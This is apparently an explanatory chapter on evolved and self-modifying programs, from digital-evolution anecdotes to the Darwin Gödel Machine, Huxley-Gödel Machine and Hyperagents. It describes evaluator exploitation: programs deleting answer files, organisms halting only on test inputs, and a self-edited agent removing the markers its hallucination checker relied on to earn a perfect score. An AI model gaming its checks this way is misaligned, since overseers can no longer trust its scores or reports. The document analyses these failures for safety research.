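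The evaluator scored the circuit correctly, since the circuit did distinguish the tones. But every test took place on the same chip in the same laboratory, so the score could not show that the circuit depended on features of that environment. A circuit that would work on any chip got the same score as one that would work only on this chip. Testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures would have distinguished between these circuits, but it would have required more testing per candidate.

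Thompson deliberately let the search go beyond conventional design methods, and that same freedom also produced a circuit he describes as highly efficient. Human designers avoid stray physical effects because these are hard to predict, and avoiding them also makes their circuits portable. A coding agent could acquire a similar weakness if all its tests ran on one machine and it came to rely on some quirk of the software installed there.

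### Three cases from a collection

Thompson's circuit is one of the stories Lehman and colleagues gathered. They sent a call to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes.

GenProg repairs programs by evolving changes to their code, scoring each changed program by the number of tests it passes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers to be out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran, after which it and all the other candidates received perfect scores.

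Both results exploited a flaw in the evaluator. The empty list gave one version an advantage over its competitors. After the deletion, every candidate had the same perfect score, so the program that made it gained no advantage and the search could no longer select good programs over bad ones. This was possible only because candidates could change the evaluator's data.

In the second case, Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs of the same general type as Ray's cope with high mutation rates. To isolate that effect, he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system eliminated it. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise anyway.

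Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test, then replicated faster than before once back in the main population. He changed the test to use the same random mixture of inputs as the main population, which only partly solved the problem. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. This requires a record of descent like the one the artificial-life platform Avida keeps.

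The organisms exploited a flaw in the evaluator, which they could do at first because the test inputs had a regularity nobody had noticed. This matters for safety because the test measured exactly the right property, the replication rate, and its results still wrongly predicted how the organisms would behave elsewhere.

In the third case, the search found a new capability. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they first used MAP-Elites to evolve a large variety of gaits in simulation, grouped by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the group in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty, but the search found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. A search for the single fastest gait would probably have discarded this one.

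### Why none of this requires intention

People describe such results as if the systems were scheming. Lehman and colleagues write that Ofria's organisms were in effect "playing dead", and Ray told the Messenger, a University of Delaware newsletter, that "they kept coming up with ways to exploit each other". This language is harmless as shorthand, but the mechanisms are much simpler than scheming.

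Suppose, to use invented numbers for Ofria's test, that 1,000 mutants would replicate faster in the main population, and that one of them also happens to stop copying when it receives the test's inputs. The test removes the other 999, and the survivor's descendants multiply faster than the rest of the population. The test has selected for fast replication combined with halting on those inputs, even though nothing in the organism represents a test or an experimenter.

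The other cases work in the same way. Tierra's parasite contains no instruction about hosts. It searches for a routine marked 1100, as its ancestors did, and the nearest one happens to belong to a neighbour. H59 needed only a line of code that wrote a name in a slot, and Eurisko's bookkeeping then assigned the credit. Thompson's circuit is an arrangement of wiring. Copying, variation and differences in which versions survive are enough to produce all of these results.

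A system can therefore behave well under test and differently afterwards without any plan to deceive. An agent built on a language model might still have such a plan, since a model can describe the test it is taking and reason about how to pass. The behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right, and showing that a system lacks intentions would not make its test results trustworthy.

### How far the cases apply to language-model agents

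These anecdotes don't show how often such surprises happen, because Lehman and colleagues picked a "greatest hits" selection and there is no count of the runs that went as planned. They believe the most common source of surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. That belief is informed by long experience, but it can't be turned into a probability that a given agent will exploit its evaluator. The collection does show that such failures have occurred in many laboratories, on many kinds of problem, and in experiments run by competent people.

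The source of variation has also changed. Tierra, Thompson's search and Ofria's organisms relied on blind mutation, making random changes whether or not they were likely to help. An agent built on a language model may read its own code and the logs of its failed attempts before it proposes a change. Blind mutation would hardly work on such an agent. Ray designed a special instruction set for Tierra because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, and Lenat ran into the same problem when Eurisko altered large pieces of code.

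Eurisko fits the contrast less well. Its first changes to the wargame fleet were random, but it soon used its own heuristics to decide what to change. In a separate simulation of biological evolution, Lenat reports almost no progress with random mutation and rapid progress when heuristics guided it. Eurisko was a self-modifying system that guided its own changes and had access to its own evaluator, and it produced H59. It is the closest precedent for today's agents among the older cases, but it is only one case and had a good deal of human help.

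Better-informed proposals could make exploits more or less common, and the old cases don't settle which. A model that reads the scoring code may notice a loophole that blind mutation would need thousands of attempts to hit. It may also recognise, as GenProg could not, that nobody wants the answer files deleted. Testing a coding agent takes much longer than running a creature in Tierra, so a search can test fewer versions and is less likely to find an exploit by accident.

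These earlier systems are more informative about selection. A search that selects by score keeps a version because it scores well, whether a flipped bit or a language model produced it. In most of these cases, the score also did not clearly show what had gone wrong. People found out by following H59's behaviour step by step, inspecting GenProg's output by hand, or disabling parts of a chip. The Darwin Gödel Machine has since provided a case of objective hacking by an agent whose changes come from a language model.

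## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), Zhang and colleagues keep Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but replace the proof with tests on programming tasks. They first released the work in 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The first agent is deliberately simple. It is a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other edits files, but only by overwriting the whole file. Version A in the earlier table of coding agents had the same weakness.

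Zhang and colleagues ran separate searches on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified contains problems from real open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Java, and most of them involve writing a single file.

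### From a failed task to a new agent

In each iteration, the system first chooses a parent from the archive. In the published version, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, then analyses the parent's logs to find something to improve, although the parent is usually described as doing this itself. The model receives the parent's source code, the log of one task the parent failed, its attempted solution, and the hidden tests with their results. It then proposes one change that should make the agent better at coding in general, and writes it as a request that a software engineer could carry out.

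The parent gets this request as a coding task on its own code. It edits a copy of itself, and the edited copy is the child.

People influence these proposals in two ways. The prompt for o1 includes design advice, such as keeping tools general enough to work on any project. On SWE-bench, the program also sometimes replaces the failed task with a goal its designers wrote, such as reducing the number of empty solutions (He, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, 2026, a reanalysis of the public logs).

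The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in stages because running one on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. Every child first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive attempts another 140. Polyglot has no third stage, and a child there must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to reach the second.

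The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The program discards all other children.

### How the DGM chooses a parent

The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few working children so far. For agent i, let αᵢ be the share of tasks it solved and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The program computes

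sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

wᵢ = sᵢ · hᵢ

and picks agent i with probability pᵢ = wᵢ / Σwⱼ, where the sum runs over the archive. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible. The term s rewards performance, and h reduces an agent's weight as its working children accumulate.

Here is the calculation for an archive of three invented agents:

| Agent | Score α | Working children n | s | h | w | Chance of selection |
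|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| Y | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| Z | 0.20 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

X has the best score, but the search has already branched from it four times, so Y is the most likely parent. If none of the three had children, X would have a 61% chance of being chosen and Y 33%. Y's weight halves once it has a working child.

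Every agent with an imperfect score keeps some chance of selection, so the search never completely rules out a branch. This matters less in a short run, because an agent with a 1% chance at each draw would become a parent less than once in 80 draws on average.

### What the agents could not change

The agents could rewrite their tools, prompts and workflow. The fixed part of the system included:

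- the foundation models, whose weights stayed the same throughout;
- the evaluator, meaning the tasks, the hidden tests and the thresholds between stages;
- the rules for choosing parents and for admitting children to the archive.

The step in which o1 reads the logs also stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the selection rules or train a new foundation model, but that either would need far more computing power.

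The Darwin Gödel Machine's design rests on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting itself, since rewriting an agent is a coding task. On SWE-bench, the same model solves the tasks and writes the changes to the agent. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the changes, but OpenAI's o3-mini solves the tasks. A higher Polyglot score therefore shows that the new scaffold helps o3-mini, which is only indirect evidence that it helps Claude write the next change.

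### Results after 80 iterations

On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0% with the same language model on the same 200 tasks. Closed commercial agents did better at the time, and by February 2026 the best score on the full benchmark was 80.9%. The DGM's score is no longer high, so its result is interesting because of how the agent improved.

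On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the search used to select agents. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so the smaller set was not unusually easy for it. The best agent probably scored higher on the 50 tasks because the search had picked it for its results on them. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well by chance, a bias that the Statistical Gödel Machine is designed to control.

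The SWE-bench scores cover 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the search chose parent agents by their results on these same tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports defective tests or task descriptions in at least 59.4% of 138 benchmark tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve.

The changes behind the best SWE-bench agent are mostly things a human engineer might have added. One lets the editor show a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file. Another lets it replace a passage of text only if that exact passage occurs once in the file, so the agent can't change the wrong place. This second change produced agent 24, and a large part of the archive descends from it. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one.

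One of the changes also shows how a benchmark can shape an agent. The agent now checks whether its solution is empty or modifies only test files. If so, it undoes its work and starts again, up to three attempts in total, with a reminder to change the main source code. This makes sense on SWE-bench, where a solution that changes only the tests can't fix the bug. But if a user asked the agent to write a missing test and change nothing else, then, judging from the published code, it would discard a correct solution and try again with a reminder to edit the files the user wanted left alone. The benchmark contains no such requests, so this fault doesn't lower the agent's score during the search.

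Scores dipped twice along the best agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, and later agents on the same branch outperformed all earlier ones. But the dips are weaker evidence for keeping an archive than they seem, because the scores are noisy. By one estimate, repeated tests of the same agent could give SWE-bench scores with a standard deviation of up to about 3.3 percentage points, so a small dip could be due to chance.

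### Comparing the DGM with simpler versions

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing one at a time. In one version, the first agent wrote every change, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Another had no archive and always continued from the latest working agent. They also tried a greedy version, which always chose the best-scoring agent as the parent.

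| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy, best agent is the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive did very badly, but it is a poor test of whether stepping stones matter because it doesn't select by score. It moves to each new working agent even when that agent is worse. The greedy version is closer to the strict search that got stuck at 48 in the earlier example. It beat the version without an archive by a wide margin, which suggests that much of the archive's value comes from the ability to return to a good agent after a bad change. The remaining gap between the greedy version and the full system, about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, is a better estimate of what branching from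 weaker agents adds.

Those gaps come from very few runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over the single runs of the simpler versions is probably not luck. They report no repeats for SWE-bench, where a run takes about two weeks and costs roughly $22,000, compared with $10,000 for either the version without an archive or the one with a fixed editor. The comparison is therefore less even than it looks, because the full DGM spent more than twice as much money over the same number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that levels off. Running the cheaper versions for longer would test whether they do level off.

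### Do the improvements transfer?

An agent could also raise its score by adapting to one benchmark or to the habits of one model. The danger is greater here because o1 sees the hidden tests when it proposes a change, and could pass on hints about the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes and found no sign that the agents had memorised particular tests. They also tried the best agents in settings that had played no part in the search:

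| Search that produced the agent | New setting | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

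The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to Polyglot, scoring 28.9% compared with 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Its search had never used a Polyglot task, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

The Polyglot agent's results are less convincing. The agent more than doubled the first agent's score with o3-mini, but it gained only a little over one point with either Claude model, which could easily be noise. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. A more natural reading is that the first agent's scaffold suited o3-mini badly, and that much of what the search found corrected this.

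It also weakens the assumption behind self-improvement in that run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes, and the final scaffold was hardly better than the first at Polyglot tasks when run with Claude. The final scaffold may still have been better at editing its own code, but that is a different kind of task, and the Polyglot score does not show it.

Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on tasks in all of them.

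### How much did the agents learn from their failures?

Unlike blind mutation, a language model can read about a failure before proposing a change. The older evolved systems left open whether this matters. One test relies on the DGM randomly choosing which of the parent's failed tasks the model reads about. If reading about that failure steers the change, the child should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed.

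He found no such advantage. In the 145 changes where the comparison was possible, the child solved the chosen task 12 times, when chance would predict 16.4. The success rate was 8.3% on the chosen task and 11.6% on the parent's other failures. This difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that reading about a failure made things worse. But if there had been a real advantage of 10 percentage points, the comparison would have had a 96% chance of detecting it.

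The proposals help explain this. Zhang and colleagues had asked for general improvements, and early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures in two projects with the same suggestion, to let the editor change a range of lines. The agent that implemented the suggestion never saw the failure. Such a change may help equally with many tasks, and He's test cannot detect that kind of benefit.

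In the main SWE-bench run, changes raised the score by an average of only 1.1 points, with a typical change repairing about 7 of 58 tasks and breaking about 6. The score could still rise by 30 points because some changes helped a good deal while others did damage, and selection can build on the ones that help.

He simulated this with changes that have no effect on average but vary as much as the real ones, using the DGM's own selection rules. The median best score was 51%, close to the real 50%, and 90% of the simulated runs ended between 37% and 65%. The simulation uses figures from the real run, so it shows that selection among such changes would be enough to produce the result, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The range is also wide, and when he simulated the version with a fixed editor, 90% of runs ended between 31% and 59%. Single runs that finish at 50% and 39% are therefore weak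 evidence about which design is better.

The language model still clearly helps to produce changes that work. About half of the children in the main SWE-bench run could still edit code, far more than random mutation would have left working. But the evidence from He is against the more specific claim that the model can identify why the parent failed and fix that.

In He's analysis, the average effect of a change fell as the run went on, although one would expect better agents to write better changes if improvements compound. Self-editing did improve the share of attempts that produced a working agent, from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. When the first agent wrote every change, that share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the agents it had to edit looked less and less like itself. This kind of advantage has a limit, since the share can't exceed 100%.

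*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) makes the related criticism that each change depends on a single agent's attempt at a single task. It instead compares how several agents approached the same task and looks for habits that helped.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tested related search methods on a smaller scale, running each method twelve times and taking final scores from tasks the search had never used. Their own method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57.4% to 65.2% on Polyglot and GPT-4o from 22.0% to 28.4%. These gains are more trustworthy than a score on the selection tasks. They are much smaller than the DGM's, but the starting agents and models were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, most of Claude's gain came before the main search started. Claude began at 82.3%, the best of 96 trial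 changes reached 85.1%, and the full search ended at 86.6%.

Neither He nor Darzi and colleagues reran the original DGM, so their work leaves only one published run showing the rise to 50.0% on SWE-bench.

### Removing the evidence of fabricated tool use

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM on the problem of fabricated tool calls. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long log in its context, it sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. In one example, it wrote a report of six passing tests that had never run. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fabricated report stayed in the agent's context, and the agent later treated it as evidence that its code worked.

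The experiment ran for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no fabricated tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the language model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

To detect fabrication, the agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the model made up a tool call by imitating earlier parts of the log, it was likely to copy the markers too. The evaluator therefore searched the model's own text for markers, which should never appear there.

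Agent 96 scored 1.67, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, including deleting a supposed tool result when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this as a genuine but partial solution. Deleting the text can keep the agent from relying on invented results later, but it does not stop the model from inventing them.

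Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem. Its code no longer wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent a test run, but it had no markers to copy, so the evaluator found none and gave the agent a perfect score.

The change looks harmless. It replaces three lines of markers with a record of the tool's name, input and result, with a comment in the code about using a structured format instead of text markers. A programmer who didn't know about the evaluator might well have approved it. The agent couldn't see the checking code when it made the change, and we can't tell from the published change whether it guessed what the markers were for or was only tidying up. As with Eurisko's H59, the search would have rewarded the result either way.

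Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code because they had found that agents hacked the objective more often when the code was visible. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, the finding is some evidence that a language model is more likely to produce an exploit when it can read the scoring code, which could not be tested with the older systems.

Hiding the evaluator's code from the agents and preventing them from editing it was not enough, because the log it examined came from code that they could rewrite. GenProg had a similar weakness, and one candidate program deleted the files of correct answers. A safer design would have the sandbox record every tool call independently of the agent's code and compare this record with the tool calls reported in the model's output.

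People discovered the problem by looking at the changes. Sakana AI credits the recorded lineage, which let the researchers see exactly which edit had removed the markers, although a record of edits does not by itself explain why a result arose. Sakana AI also says that the DGM removed the markers "in some cases", so agent 114 may not have been the only one. A perfect score after two changes is a fairly obvious reason to look more closely, but an exploit that raised the score by a few points midway through a long lineage would have been easier to miss.

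### The safety case and what it leaves open

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for thinking their experiments were safe. The agents ran in isolated sandboxes that limited their access to the host computer and the network, and each run had a strict time limit. The agents could modify only their own Python code, and the search rewarded only performance on the chosen tests. The researchers monitored scores and code changes, and the archive kept every step for later inspection. They did not use the resulting agents in real software projects, and they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

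These measures mainly limit the damage a bad agent can do during the experiment. They provide much less assurance about how an evolved agent would behave outside it. Zhang and colleagues warn anyone who downloads the code that it runs untrusted programs written by a model, and that these may "behave destructively" because of limits in the model's ability or alignment. They consider openly malicious actions very unlikely with the models they used.

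Human oversight consisted of watching the experiments and reviewing changes, but the system could test a change and add the new agent to the archive without anyone's approval. Zhang and colleagues list the role of humans among their open questions. Oversight could become part of the score, or a model trained on human preferences could act as a judge, but they expect either approach to be hard to scale and make reliable.

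It is also unclear whether people will still be able to understand the agents after many rounds of changes. A complete record is less useful if the code has become too complicated to follow. Reviewing the DGM's best agents was not very demanding, because they came from a fairly short search and their changes were mostly ordinary software features.

It is also unclear how to make a self-modifying agent keep its safety rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search might improve safety if the evaluator measured it, and the hallucination experiment was a first attempt at this. Agent 96 gives that idea some support, but agent 114 shows how it can fail. They also suggest including a part that the agent can't modify, which would evaluate the rest of the system and could stop it, similar to the protected code that Lenat added to Eurisko. They say they are confident that their work was never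 unsafe, but that larger versions could be.

A fixed evaluator also has drawbacks. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that systems like the DGM are exposed to reward hacking, and to benchmarks that become too easy, because their standard of success never changes. Its method therefore lets the search change the evaluators too, but accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers it did not help produce. That check must be reliable, and the agents must not be able to influence it.

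The DGM's procedure for making changes was fixed too. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes much of that procedure editable, though its main experiments still use a parent-selection rule written by people.

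## Hyperagents, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and AIDE²: changing how changes are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results leave open whether an agent that solves more tasks also writes better changes to agents. A more direct test would vary only the improver, meaning the agent that writes the changes. Researchers would give two improvers the same starting agent and the same number of attempts, then compare the best agent each one produced.

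Even if the newer improver clearly outperformed the older one, that would not show that improvement compounds. In a hypothetical example, the first improver raises a score by 4 points in 50 attempts and its successor raises it by 6. If every later improver also adds 6 points, progress stays steady at that faster rate. It keeps accelerating only if the third improver adds more than 6 points and the fourth adds more than the third, even though the remaining tasks are probably harder.

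Three projects have worked on parts of this problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine still uses coding scores, but it judges an agent by its descendants' results as well as its own. Hyperagents makes the improver's own code editable. AIDE² came closest to the direct test by using an agent from its own search as the improver.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

In the earlier table of coding agents, version C scored 33 and version B scored 46, but C's best descendant reached 63, while B's reached only 48. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) calls this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch, meaning that an agent's current score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will become.

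This can happen for several reasons. A change like C's new tool may raise the score only after a second change. Other changes, such as retrying failed tasks, raise the score at once but give later versions little to build on. Redesigning an agent is also a different job from fixing a bug in a software project, so skill at one doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. A high score may also be due to luck.

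Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade, a term Wang and colleagues take from Julian Huxley. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected performance of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP_π(T, a) = E[ max U(a′), over all a′ in the final clade of a ]

Here T is the tree of agents so far, π is the rule the search follows, and U(a′) is the share of tasks agent a′ solves. E averages over the ways the rest of the search might go. This version assumes that the search correctly identifies the best agent in the clade. In the general definition, the search picks an agent by its own final ranking, which may be wrong.

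An agent's CMP depends on both the agent and how many more changes there is time to make. An agent with a promising but half-finished tool has a high CMP if there is time for 50 more changes, and a much lower one if there is time for only one.

### The link to the Gödel machine

Theorem 1 states that, under certain assumptions, access to a CMP oracle is sufficient to implement the Gödel machine. An oracle is an imaginary source that always gives the exact value. The assumptions are:

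- only the final agent's performance counts, with no reward along the way;
- tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before;
- the machine knows the utility function completely, and searching for proofs costs nothing;
- the budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

In this simplified setting, the machine continues with either the parent or the child at each step, and that agent produces the next child. When the budget runs out, the machine returns either the last parent or the last child.

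The proof follows from this arrangement because once the machine has chosen an agent, it can return only that agent or one of its descendants. The expected final result of the choice is therefore the chosen agent's CMP. Comparing the parent's CMP with the child's gives the decision that a Gödel machine would reach by proof, and a tie goes to the parent. If the parent solves 50% of the tasks and the child 45%, but their CMPs are 53% and 60%, the machine continues with the child.

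The proof is short because it assumes an oracle for the quantity that is hard to compute. Schmidhuber's machine has a single lifetime and must account for the resources its proof search uses, but the theorem's assumptions remove both constraints. The oracle's values must also account for how the machine will make later choices, since these affect the value of the present one. The theorem therefore identifies a quantity worth estimating, but it gives no guarantee for a search that uses an estimate.

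### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP

The estimate is the clade's success rate, which is the number of tests that the agent and its descendants have passed divided by the number they have taken. In the earlier example, with 100 tests per version, B's clade has passed 94 out of 200, or 47%. C's clade has passed 153 out of 300, or 51%, so C now ranks above B.

Before C had any children, though, its estimate was 33%, the same as its own score. The method can recognise a stepping stone only after some of its descendants have done well. It also uses the average of past results, whereas CMP concerns the best future one. Wang and colleagues reduce this gap by giving more tests to agents that have done well, so these agents count for more in the average.

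The program chooses parents partly at random, so low-ranked agents can also have children. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution around the success rate of the agent's clade, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is wide when a clade has had few tests, so an agent with little evidence against it can still be chosen. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, which favours the clades that look best.

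The program also decides separately when to create agents and when to test them. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each new child in batches, it runs one test at a time and can stop testing an agent after a series of failures. It creates a new agent when the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine achieved

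Wang and colleagues compared their method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as a single agent that edits its own full codebase. SICA always branches from the highest-scoring agent so far.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper first tested how well each method's measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction. On SWE-bench, an agent's own score had a correlation of 0.44 in SICA's search and 0.29 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's, while the clade estimate reached 0.78. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.27, 0.38 and 0.63, in the same order. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA.

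An agent's own score is therefore a weak predictor, but the comparison exaggerates the advantage of the clade estimate. A score from 60 tasks is often off by about 6 points by chance, which weakens any correlation. The clade estimate also uses the agent's other descendants, which don't exist when the search first has to decide whether to branch from that agent. Wang and colleagues did leave out the branch containing the best descendant, because including it would have made the test circular.

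They then gave every method the same starting agent and 800 tests:

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, and Wang and colleagues give one figure per method with no error range. The saving in computing time is much larger, but some of it comes from keeping every processor busy instead of waiting for a batch of tests to finish, which is unrelated to choosing better parents.

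In a larger experiment with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The best agent also improved on tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had never used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its first ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people. All three used GPT-5 mini. The improvement over the ancestor is fairly convincing, but the lead over SWE-agent is a single task, which is enough to call the agent "human-level" but not "better than human".

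One evolved agent had changed how it modified itself. When asked for one self-modification, it carried out several rounds. Wang and colleagues present this as an interesting find and do not test whether the agent's descendants were any better. They also found agents that saved their edits in patch files and later edited those files, which produced nested records of changes that the researchers struggled to read.

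### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's step for proposing changes is fixed. A second agent could improve that step, but the second agent would also be fixed, and improving it would take a third. *Hyperagents*, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues revised in November 2026, avoids this regress by putting everything into one program.

A hyperagent has two components in the same editable Python program. The task agent does the job that the evaluator scores, and the meta agent is the improver. The meta agent may edit any file in the program, including its own code. When it edits itself, the child hyperagent uses the edited meta agent to produce the next generation. The researchers combined this design with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and called the result DGM-Hyperagents.

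The first version is very simple. Its task agent passes the task to a foundation model and returns the reply. Its meta agent gets a shell, a file-editing tool, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left, along with an instruction to modify any part of the code.

The foundation model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents were still fixed. That rule is almost the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it compares each agent's score with the average of the three best agents so far instead of with 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 gets a performance weight of 0.5 when the top three average 0.5, but only 0.27 once they average 0.6.

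In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let the system edit this rule as well. They report early signs that it can rediscover and adapt known search strategies, and they consider the extension feasible. It is not yet known whether the system can reliably find better rules than those people design carefully. Letting it edit the rule would also remove a safeguard, because a version could then survive by changing how the system selects parents, much as Eurisko's H59 inflated its own Worth.

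### Reviewing papers and training robots

Coding is a poor test of whether the system has become better at improving agents, because solving the tasks and editing the agent both involve code. DGM-Hyperagents therefore also ran on two other kinds of task. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot with reinforcement learning. The agent wrote reward functions for walking during the search, and for raising the robot's body as high as possible in the final test.

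Each method had five runs of 100 iterations. The table gives the median score on the test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
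| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Part of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 came from learning the output format. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its replies weren't in a format the evaluator could read. The task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.5 if accepted and rejected papers were equally common, as the percentages in one of the system's saved notes imply they were. The gain from about 0.5 to 0.710 is therefore more informative. An existing reviewer agent designed by people scored 0.630.

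The same problem affects the comparison with a fixed meta agent. That version's median of 0.0 means that at least three of its five runs never produced a readable answer on the test. This is evidence that the first meta agent worked poorly, but much weaker evidence about how good the later ones became. The robot results are better evidence, because the version with a fixed meta agent made progress there and still finished well behind.

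*Hyperagents* reports that both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.05) under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the test compared five pairs of runs, its exact two-sided version can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the researchers must have used a one-sided test or an approximation. Five runs are still much better evidence than the single runs behind most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's results.

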